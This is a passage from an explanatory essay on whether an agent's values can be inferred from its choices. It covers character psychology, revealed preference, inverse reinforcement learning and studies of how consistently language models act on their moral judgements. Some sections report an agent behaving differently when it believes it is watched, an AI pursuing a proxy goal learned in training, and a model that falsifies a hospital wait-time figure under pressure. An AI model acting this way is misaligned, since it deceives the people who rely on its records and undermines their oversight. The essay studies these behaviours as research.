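Epstein and Vranas therefore disagree mainly about whether the situations we have seen are a fair sample of the ones we care about. Epstein once conceded that the formula's assumptions are "rarely met in real-life situations". Watching Kant's grocer charge fair prices in his village shop for another twenty years would tell us little more about how he would behave at the railway kiosk, but watching him for a week at a market in a strange town might tell us more.

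Vranas also cites results that Hartshorne and his colleagues published in 1930. They added up children's scores on 23 tests of deception, and on smaller sets of tests for cooperation, inhibition and persistence. The correlations between the totals were only .049 to .361. Vranas takes this as evidence against Epstein, but these correlations are between different traits, so they don't show that one large set of honesty tests would fail to predict another. They do suggest that an honest child need not be especially cooperative or persistent, which is a good reason to doubt general verdicts such as "a good person".

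### Which situations belong together

We can't always tell from the outside which situations are alike. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and recorded when each became aggressive. One child was unlikely to lash out verbally when another child teased him, while a second child was more likely to. They looked for each child's pattern across situations, such as being teased by a peer or warned by an adult, and explained it by what the situation meant to the child. A man who is defensive at the office, relaxed at dinner and defensive again at the bowling alley may look erratic until we notice that people criticised him at the office and the bowling alley.

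Even someone who wants only to predict conduct therefore has a reason to care about motives. If the grocer is protecting his good name, his conduct in the shop helps predict what he'll do in other places where customers come back. If he thinks it wrong to take advantage of people, it helps predict what he'll do at the kiosk. We can't find out which motive he has by watching him longer in the shop.

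The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have *mixed traits*, which appear in many kinds of situation but are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A woman might, for example, help readily unless helping could make her look foolish. Knowing this would help us understand why she gives up a weekend to nurse a neighbour but ignores a scream because nobody else has moved. It would be odd to say that she has no character, and not very useful to call her a good or bad person.

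### Comparing people

An employer may only need to know whether a candidate is more honest than the other applicants, not whether she is a good person. The psychologists Ross and Nisbett argue that even low correlations support some comparisons. If one person behaves admirably and another deplorably in the same situation, we should think the first much more likely than the second to behave admirably in the next one.

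Vranas replies that we seldom see two people behave so differently in the same situation. When people are tempted to do wrong in an experiment, hardly anyone does anything admirable, since refusing to shock an innocent man is only a duty. When a beggar asks for money, hardly anyone acts admirably or deplorably. He adds that being better than most people doesn't make someone good, because good people might be very rare.

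The second reply is correct, but the employer needn't worry about it. The first is less of a problem for her than it seems, because she can arrange the comparison herself. If she gives every applicant for the kiosk the same trial week, with unfamiliar customers and an unchecked till, she will see small differences in honesty that matter to her business, even if nobody does anything admirable or deplorable. She still has to make the trial resemble the job.

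### Praise for a single act

Vranas says his argument is not about whether actions are good or bad, so it mostly doesn't affect Hurka's kind of praise. The man who finds a dime and picks up a stranger's papers presumably does it because she needs help. The dime, like the perfume that stirred the gangster Ronnie's pity, only explains why he was in the mood to help. He deserves a little credit for this easy kindness, even if compassion is not one of his traits.

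We can also blame a single act without judging the whole person. A volunteer who gave 450 volts because he couldn't face an argument with the experimenter did something terrible, but he may have shown too little good will rather than ill will, and he may be an excellent father.

To praise or blame an act for its reasons, we have to find out what the reasons were, and people often infer them from the agent's record. When a kind man kicks a dog, for example, his friends look for an innocent explanation. If conduct in one kind of situation is a poor guide to conduct in another, how confident they should be depends on where they have seen him being kind. Years of pleasant dinners with him are weak evidence of how he treats an animal when he thinks nobody is watching. A neighbour who has often seen him from her window, alone in the garden with the dog, can say with much more confidence that he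 would never hurt it for fun.

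## Why choices alone do not fix an agent's values

Even a complete record of an agent's choices usually fits several different sets of values. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Vranas worried that we seldom have enough evidence of how people behave, but more of that evidence wouldn't solve this problem by itself. The longer the neighbour at the window watches the man and his dog, the better she can predict what he will do in the garden. To work out his values, she also has to know or assume something about what he believes and how well he gets what he wants.

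### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to avoid the problem by defining preferences in terms of choices, without mentioning mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this approach, which economists call *revealed preference*, someone who takes an apple when she could have had a pear prefers the apple. Her *utility* is just a set of numbers, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. If preferences are only patterns of choice, we don't have to infer a hidden mental state and so can't infer it wrongly.

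Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, replied that this makes it almost impossible not to maximise your own utility. If your choices are consistent, you will seem to maximise it whether you are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Kant's grocer and a grocer who cares about fairness have both chosen fair prices, so they have revealed the same preference, and the theory has no way to describe the difference between them.

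Sen also thought the approach explained very little, because it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. It does rule out some behaviour as inconsistent, such as choosing an apple over a pear and then at once doing the opposite. But if someone chooses an apple on Monday and a pear on Tuesday, we can't tell from her choices whether she has changed her mind or just likes variety.

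Sen's main objection was that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You might make the same donation to stop torture from sympathy, because hearing about it makes you feel sick, or from commitment, because you think it is wrong even though hearing about it doesn't make you feel any worse.

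The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Choices also depend on beliefs. In Arpaly's example, Eve gives Sasha vitamins that she thinks are poison. If we went only by what she chose, we would conclude that she wanted him to be healthy.

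Most economists did not follow Samuelson, and many now think of preferences as psychological. The philosopher Guala defends a view in between. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different inner causes can produce the same disposition. Kant's grocer fits this view, because his disposition to charge fair prices depends on his belief that customers will come back.

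### Working backwards from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the same problem more formally. In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, we instead watch an agent that already behaves well, such as an expert driver, and look for the reward function it is maximising.

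Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given behaviour the best possible. There are usually a great many. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good and so fits anything an agent could do.

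Some of the other values that would fit the same choices are more plausible. Suppose one courier gets 10 points for each parcel he delivers. Another gets the same, plus 4 points whenever he enters the park, and loses 4 whenever he leaves it. If every round starts and ends outside the park, and later points count as much as earlier ones, the park points cancel out. The two couriers would take the same routes, although only one of them likes being in the park.

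Ng and Russell's algorithms deal with this by adding a rule, such as choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The rule excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere. But the courier's routes don't show that his actual values are the ones the rule selects.

### The lost wallets

A small example shows what choices can and can't settle. Suppose an agent keeps finding lost wallets while other people are watching, and returns nine in ten. We assume that it chooses with some randomness but is more likely to do what it prefers. A common way to write this is:

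odds of returning the wallet = exp(*b* × *d*)

Here *d* is how much the agent prefers returning the wallet to keeping it, and *b* is how reliably it acts on its preferences. If *b* is 0, the agent is equally likely to return the wallet or keep it, whatever it prefers. If *b* is large, it nearly always does what it prefers.

Nine returns for every wallet kept means odds of 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so *b* × *d* = 2.20, and this product is all that the choices fix. Each of these agents would return nine wallets in ten:

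| *b* | *d* | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | Prefers returning wallets and is fairly reliable |
| 0.5 | 4.40 | Prefers it twice as strongly but is more erratic |
| 2 | 1.10 | Prefers it half as strongly but is more reliable |
| −1 | −2.20 | Prefers keeping wallets and tends to do the opposite of what it prefers |

The last agent is very strange, but it fits the record as well as the others do. We can exclude it anyway and set *b* to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for measuring this agent's preferences. We then know that *d* is 2.20, but not why the agent prefers to return the wallets. It may care about the owners, or about its reputation. If *d* is the sum of these two values, any split that adds up to 2.20 fits the record. The value for care could even be −1 and the value for reputation 3.20, in which case the agent would enjoy the owner's loss if its reputation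 were not at stake.

Observing another thousand wallets in public would not separate care from reputation. But suppose the agent returns six in ten when nobody is around. If its reputation is no longer at stake, those odds of 1.5 must come from care alone. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, so care accounts for 0.41 of the preference we saw in public and reputation for the remaining 1.79. Care is therefore less than a fifth of the total. The proportion would be the same for any other positive *b*, provided that the agent is equally reliable in both settings.

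The calculation also assumes that the agent *believes* it is unwatched. If it suspects a hidden camera, concern for its reputation will still have some influence on its choices. Suppose it thinks there is an 18 per cent chance that someone is watching, and gives its reputation 18 per cent of the usual weight. Caution would then explain the six returns in ten, and care would be about zero. What the calculation calls "care" could also include habit or a fear of divine punishment, since it is whatever remains once reputation is removed.

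### Separating values from competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the agent with the negative *b* is surprisingly hard to exclude. They describe an agent by its reward function and its *planner*, which is whatever turns the agent's wants into actions and includes its biases and mistakes. When a chess player walks into checkmate, we normally say that she wanted to win and planned badly, but we could also say that she wanted to lose and planned well.

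Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations don't help.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not rule out absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour. Scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that it wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. A third is that it wants to do anything other than what it does, and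 so is always mistaken.

A realistic account of a person must be much longer than the absurd explanations, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations over the realistic one.

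Even if we found the realistic account, we could reverse it by putting a minus sign in front of everything the person wants and another in front of the planner, so that the planner aims for the worst result instead of the best. The behaviour would be the same, and the program would hardly be longer. This is the same reversal as the negative *b* and negative *d*, applied to everything the person wants. An assistant that relied on the reversed account would try to give the person what they most want to avoid.

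Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversal, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that realistic accounts are complicated. They support the conjecture partly by pointing out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem would remain even if it were false, because the reversed account would still be about as simple as the realistic one.

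Asking the person doesn't help either, if we treat their answers as more behaviour. Someone who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would presumably lie when they wanted to tell us the truth.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The comparison is a little loose, because what someone wants is a fact about them, whether or not they ought to want it. But we do need a standard of good play to call the chess player's move a blunder.

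They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People already make such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Some of these assumptions are better supported than others. We have good reason to think that other people dislike pain, because their bodies and brains are much like ours and we know that we dislike it. We have less support of this kind when the agent is very unlike us.

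### What more data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much even unlimited data of various kinds would tell us about an agent's reward function, assuming we know how the agent turns its wants into choices.

We learn less from a perfect agent's choices than from an imperfect agent's. If the agent had returned every wallet, we would know only that *d* was positive. Because it failed to return one in ten, we can also tell how strong the preference is. The same applies when we ask people to compare two courses of events. If they never make mistakes, we learn mainly how they rank the options. If they make more mistakes when two options are close in value, we can also learn how far apart the options are, and with enough comparisons we could recover the rewards for everything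 that can actually happen. But this works only if people make mistakes in just the way the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues admit that human choices rarely fit such formulas exactly.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants a robot to deliver parcels as well as the expert courier doesn't need to know whether the courier likes the park. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to work out the best behaviour in the setting they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking alone doesn't show which risks are worth taking.

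The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a new setting. Suppose people hand in lost wallets at a desk, where the clerk returns a wallet to its owner half the time and keeps it otherwise. One finder values the owner getting the wallet back at 10 points and the clerk keeping it at 0. Another finder's values are the reverse. Handing in a wallet is worth 5 points on average to each of them, so they will behave the same way however long we watch. If an honest clerk takes over, handing in a wallet becomes worth 10 points to the first finder and nothing to the second.

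Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes are different in the new setting, the old data put no limit on how much the agent would value that action there, even if we knew exactly how much the agent expected to gain from every action in the old setting. The result assumes the agent can care about what its actions lead to. If the finders cared only about handing in a wallet, a new clerk would make no difference to them. But most of us hope that someone who returns a wallet cares whether the owner gets it.

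Watching the agent in several settings is therefore usually more useful than watching it for longer in one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for agents that choose with a certain kind of randomness, we can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching the same agent either in two sufficiently different environments or with two different levels of concern for the future. If we could watch the two finders under both clerks, we would soon see which of them cared about the owners.

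### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if we know what an agent wants, we may be unable to predict its choices because we don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt study this problem in AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know that it wants as many patients as possible to get well, and that it has learned exactly how patients in its training data respond. They ask whether we could predict what it would prescribe to patients who are also taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

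In the example we can't, because two different models of the world fit everything the AI has seen. This table gives the share of patients who get well with each treatment:

| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, if the AI believes model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, if the AI believes model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI will prescribe treatment 1 to the new patients if it believes model A, and treatment 0 if it believes model B. Either way, it would have prescribed treatment 1 in training. The models can differ because only 40 per cent of the training patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would have responded at that blood pressure.

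Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In a simple case like this one, we compare the lowest cure rate the AI could expect from one treatment with the highest it could expect from the other. Among the training patients who already had the right blood pressure, everyone got well on treatment 1 and half got well on treatment 0. So the AI must believe that treatment 1 would cure at least 40 per cent of patients on the drug, even if it fails for all the others. It can believe that treatment 0 would cure up to 80 per cent, which is half of the 40 per cent plus the remaining 60. Since 40 is less than 80, we can't rule out treatment 0.

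If 90 per cent of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same rates of success, treatment 1 would cure at least 90 per cent and treatment 0 at most 55. We could then be sure that the AI would not prescribe treatment 0. In this example, the prediction is safe if more than two-thirds of the training patients had the same blood pressure as the new ones. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, we can't rule out anything.

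The same method shows the limits of what we can learn about the AI's view of its own decisions. Suppose we count treatment 1 as harming a patient if she would have got well on treatment 0 but doesn't on treatment 1. The AI knows that 60 per cent of patients get well on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. It might believe that treatment 1 helps an extra 20 per cent and harms nobody. Or it might believe that treatment 1 cures 60 per cent but harms the other 40 per cent, who would all have got well on treatment 0. It would prescribe the same treatments either way. Bellot and colleagues show that we can use the AI's behaviour to narrow down how much harm it thinks it is doing, but only to a range, which here runs from none to 40 per cent of patients.

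On the reasons account, choices alone leave a large gap in what we know about an agent. A doctor who thinks a treatment harms nobody is in a very different moral position from one who thinks she is sacrificing four patients in ten by prescribing it, though both may be right to prescribe it.

Behaviour shows even less about whether the AI thinks it is being fair. By Bellot and colleagues' definition, the AI considers a decision fair to a woman if it thinks the result would have been the same had she been a man. Suppose 70 per cent of women recover on a treatment. The AI's behaviour does not limit what it may believe about how the same women would have fared as men. It may think that being men would have lowered their chance of recovery by up to 70 percentage points or raised it by up to 30. Whatever the recovery rate, it may also think that being men would have made no difference. We can therefore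 never establish from its behaviour that the AI thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is even close to fair.

These results assume that the AI is trying to make patients well. If it is instead pursuing some other goal that was correlated with good health in training, and we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't rule out any decision it might make in a new setting.

### An experiment with assigned values

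These proofs concern what is possible in principle. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tried to measure how much we can recover of an agent's values in practice, using agents whose values they had assigned. They told a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil", which made 36 profiles. They then trained other programs to work out a character's profile from how it played, using more than 10,000 games.

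The programs identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The best of them identified the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. It did better with evil characters (43 per cent on average) than with good ones (about 31 per cent). Starace and Soule think this is because characters help others for many reasons. A good character may help out of compassion, and a neutral one to follow a rule or keep the balance, whereas betraying someone who trusts you has fewer innocent explanations. Uhlmann and colleagues similarly found that people learn more about a person from a theft than from a gift to charity.

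More evidence of the same kind helped only a little. When Starace and Soule redesigned the game so that encounters testing a character's values filled 81 per cent of the map instead of 30, the accuracy of one type of program rose from about 19 to 23 per cent. By then, the programs also had the characters' own questions as evidence.

The success at inferring motivations is less encouraging than it looks, because the game contained objects that characters with different motivations would treat differently. For example, a golden idol is valuable but heavy enough to slow a character down, so someone who wants money will take it and someone in a hurry will leave it. The motives of Kant's grocer are harder to infer because he faces no such choice in his shop.

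The failure to recover moral outlooks is also hard to interpret, because the characters may not always have had the outlooks they were assigned. In one example, a prison warden offers a "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports him to the authorities. The scoring system nevertheless gave this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. Starace and Soule say such behaviour is widespread in their data and probably comes from the model's safety training. If the model wasn't acting on the assigned outlook, no observer could have recovered it from the model's behaviour.

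The same model also played every part in all the training games. When Starace and Soule tried the programs on games played by three other models, accuracy fell to between 11 and 22 per cent for moral outlooks and to about 60 per cent for motivations. They did not retrain the programs, so the other models' outlooks may be no harder to recover. But an observer who has learned to infer one agent's values may badly misjudge another's, even when both agents are playing the same part.

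### How people manage it

People infer each other's values all the time, often well enough to decide whom to trust. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) models how they do it. In its experiments, one player chose between two ways of paying both players, and another player tried to predict the choice. The recipient could do nothing in return, so the chooser had little reason to build a reputation or return a favour. The choice therefore depended mainly on how much the chooser cared about each person's payment and the gap between the two payments.

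One choice can have several motives. Suppose a chooser can give both players 3 points, or take 5 for herself and give the other player 1. If she picks the equal split, she may want the other player to do well, or she may just dislike inequality. To separate these motives, we can offer her a second choice, where she gets 3 points either way and the other player gets 3 or 5. Someone who only dislikes inequality will choose the equal split again, while someone who wants the other player to do well may give the other player 5. Stanley and colleagues drew the payments at random from 1 to 5 so that their participants would face many such conflicts.

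In their model, an observer starts with a rough idea of how much weight people give to their own payments, other people's payments, being behind and being ahead. After each choice, the observer shifts belief towards the weights that made the choice more likely. This method, *Bayesian* inference, also works for the wallets. Suppose we think it equally likely that the agent cares only about owners or only about its reputation. Both would return nine wallets in ten when watched, so a hundred public returns would leave the two equally likely. When truly unwatched, the agent that cares about owners would return nine in ten and the other would return half. A single unwatched return would make us 64 per cent confident that the agent cares about owners, and five in a row would raise that to 95 per cent.

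The model predicted participants' guesses better than the non-Bayesian alternatives that Stanley and colleagues tried, and better than over 15,000 models in which observers sort people into types such as "selfish" and "generous". People seem to judge others by degrees, but the observers' initial expectations were partly wrong. Most choosers gave some weight to a stranger's payment, though about nine times as much to their own, and they disliked being ahead more than being behind. Observers correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but at first they thought choosers would mind being behind more.

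The model also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assumption. Its version of *b* is always positive, which rules out a chooser who tends to pick what they like less. That is sensible for people choosing between small payments, but less safe for someone with an addiction, who may repeatedly choose what they wish they didn't want.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a list of the values that matter in a given setting. They assume that each agent adds these values up with its own weights, and they use comparisons and demonstrations to learn those weights and what the values mean in practice. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. A list makes the problem much easier,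 but the method can't discover a value that isn't on it. If "reputation" were missing from the list for the wallets, the method would have to count the agent's concern for its good name as something else, probably care. In the road network, the values also tended to go together, which made it harder to tell how much weight a driver gave to each.

Nearly all these methods also assume that the agent's values stay the same across situations. Cao and colleagues' method requires the same rewards in both environments, and the wallet calculation works only if the agent cares as much about owners in private as in public. That may not be true. Some people are kinder in company because company cheers them up. If such a person returned fewer wallets when alone, we would attribute the whole difference to reputation and underestimate how much they cared about the owners when other people were around.

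## Whether an AI system's outputs show a stable character

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may not have values at all, let alone stable ones. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. It isn't obvious that a system that works this way can be honest or kind, even when its answers are.

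### Traits as patterns of output

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined a model's traits by its outputs alone, setting aside what happens inside it. On their definition, a trait is a score on some measure of behaviour, such as the percentage of questions a model answers truthfully. The model has the trait consistently if its score stays about the same when we test it on another sample of questions. A character is a collection of such traits.

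This lets us say that one model is more truthful than another without saying anything about their minds. But a model's score can be steady even when its individual answers aren't. If a model answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, its score on a hundred of them would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent, so it would seem fairly consistent. To rule this out, we also have to check whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

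Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioural test of intention. Suppose a user reports a heart attack, and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the user says that an ambulance is already on its way, and the model recommends aspirin instead, then by this test it had intended to get the user to call an ambulance. The man walking to the shop for a hammer also passes, since he would turn back if he remembered that he had one.

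Larger models generally passed more often when the goal was helpful. No model consistently passed for unethical means to an end, such as advising a user to spread rumours about a boss to get the boss's job. Llama models tended to fail because they chose the unethical option even when the user's goal didn't require it, so by this test they didn't intend it as a means.

A thermostat also passes the test, since it turns on the heating only when the room is cold. So the test can show which outcome a system's behaviour depends on, but not whether the system cares about that outcome.

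### Whether a model has reasons of its own

Some people think a model has no reasons at all, so we can assess only its conduct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses words such as "belief" and "value" for what it measures, but warns readers not to take them as evidence of human-like cognition or intentionality. If models have no reasons, they deserve no moral credit for giving good advice.

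The usual reply is that we can attribute beliefs and goals to a system wherever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this view. We can predict a chess program's moves much better by supposing it wants to win than by studying its circuits, and Dennett thought a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. Ward and colleagues quote a similar proposal from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that a model believes something in a behavioural sense if it consistently says so when asked. Schwitzgebel marks this kind of belief with an asterisk because it leaves out conscious experience.

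The reply meets most of the requirements of the dispositional account, but fewer of those of the reasons account. Arpaly doesn't require an agent to reflect on its reasons or endorse them, as Huckleberry Finn shows, so a model's inability to reflect as people do wouldn't show that it fails the reasons account. But she requires moral concern, which she treats as a kind of desire. A model could want a user to recover if wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about. But if wanting also involves feeling, success in predicting the model's behaviour is weak evidence that it wants anything.

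The reply also depends on the predictions coming true. "It values honesty" is a useful description of a model only if it helps us predict what the model will do in cases we haven't tried. If the model's answers change whenever we rephrase the question, even Dennett's followers have little reason to describe it that way.

### What models say and what they choose

An early test compared models' general principles with their verdicts on particular cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 what matters to right and wrong, such as whether someone acted unfairly. They also asked how wrong various acts were, such as copying a classmate's answers in a final exam. Each model was reasonably consistent within each set of questions. But according to MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models'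 answers about principles accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their verdicts on particular acts, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy. That seems too strong, because a hypocrite pretends to have values, and someone whose principles don't fit their verdicts may just be muddled. The study also compared two kinds of judgement and didn't test how the models would act. *Virtue Semantics*, from 2025, came closer to testing that. It used several methods to measure how much Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 valued one virtue relative to another. All the models were somewhat inconsistent across the methods, and even the most consistent model's values didn't match its choices of action in simple dilemmas very well.

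*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each option expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5 answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between the values a model professed in the questionnaire and the values it chose in the multiple-choice questions was only .32 on average. It was .41 for the 47 people who took a shorter version, so people show this kind of mismatch too.

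On the Reddit questions, the models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of .99 to 1 between every pair. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have converged on the same values. The scores may also reflect the questions as much as the models. If someone asks how to pay off a debt, the cautious option may be the best advice, whatever the adviser cares about. The average human profile also correlated at .99 with the models', which fits this explanation.

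*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing a model's judgement and its choice in the same situation. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana has to enter her hospital's average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus and Dana will keep her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana in a separate conversation, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

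Across the scenarios that passed screening, OLMo-3 acted against its own moral judgement about one time in five. Each scenario had a twin without the pressure, in which the bonus and the threat to Dana's job were removed. OLMo-3 contradicted itself less often in the twins, so switching from judging to acting doesn't fully explain the gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable gap. Tulu 3 and Meta's model started from the same base model and differ in their later training, so the later training seems to affect whether a model acts on its own judgement.

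Letting OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgements. In the hospital scenario, however, obeying the rule and caring about honest records lead to the same act, so this result could reflect either moral reflection or rule-following. Reblitz-Richardson then tried scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't there, and reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule. This suggests that the rule influenced the models more than concern for the people it was meant to protect.

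### Whether the choices form a pattern

We can also ask whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. If an agent ranks moral wrongs by how bad they are, and thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than disrespect, it should also think cruelty is worse than disrespect. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this in Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They described a violation of each of seven moral principles and asked which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They did this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

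In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking when the model only had to favour the worse violation at least half the time. Only 8 sets fitted when it had to do so nine times in ten, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2. Chance would produce far fewer than 36, though Wasson and colleagues find the results disappointing. Seven items can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and 21 coin tosses can come out in about 2.1 million ways, so coin tosses would produce a ranking only about once in 400 sets.

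However, swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model that always picked the first option could produce a perfect ranking if the pairs followed a fixed list, and swapping the order would reverse it. So some of the 36 rankings may reflect the order of the options more than the models' moral judgments.

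Averaging hides all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that the model calls the first violation in the pair worse.

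| Comparison | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm vs theft | .90 | .60 | .75 |
| Theft vs disloyalty | .90 | .20 | .55 |
| Harm vs disloyalty | .40 | .90 | .65 |
| Resulting ranking | None: the choices go in a circle | Harm, disloyalty, theft | Harm, theft, disloyalty |

The models in this study also had to answer without reasoning first, because the researchers read the probabilities from the first word of the answer. Reasoning might or might not make the rankings steadier.

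In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed nine models in three jobs: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In one job, the model advises a confused elderly customer and must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan. In another, it must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without permission, and in the third, whether to answer a question about data policy or just send a link. They wrote each dilemma in five ways that differed only in wording, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

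Rewording a dilemma without changing its stakes shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well in one job was also a weak predictor of doing well in the others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines stability with three other kinds of coherence, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .99 for the chemical leak and .21 for the data policy.

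Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can have aligned values, but their results suggest a less drastic conclusion. Claude Sonnet recommended the plan in 96 per cent of runs when the fee was trivial and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's pension. Averaged over wordings, most models' recommendations either moved in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed the same. Near the price at which a model's recommendation changes, a phrase may be enough to tip it, much as small things sway people when two options are close. That could explain some of the largest gaps, but it doesn't excuse a model whose advice about spending half a pension depends on the phrasing.

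Libert and colleagues mention that the instability may arise because a model has a settled policy that wording disturbs, or because it has no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. Averaging over many wordings can't easily distinguish these explanations, because even a model with no settled policy could have a stable average. The average would also be little use to the customer, who gets an answer to only one wording.

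Other results are more encouraging. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked models from nine families to rank five responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, and found an average consistency of 90.3 per cent over repeated runs. But repeating a question mostly tests whether a model behaves consistently when the same situation recurs. People also behave quite consistently when a situation recurs, but much less so across different situations. The best models available by December 2026 are stronger than those tested in all these studies, and may be more consistent.

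### Appropriate outputs and relevant reasons

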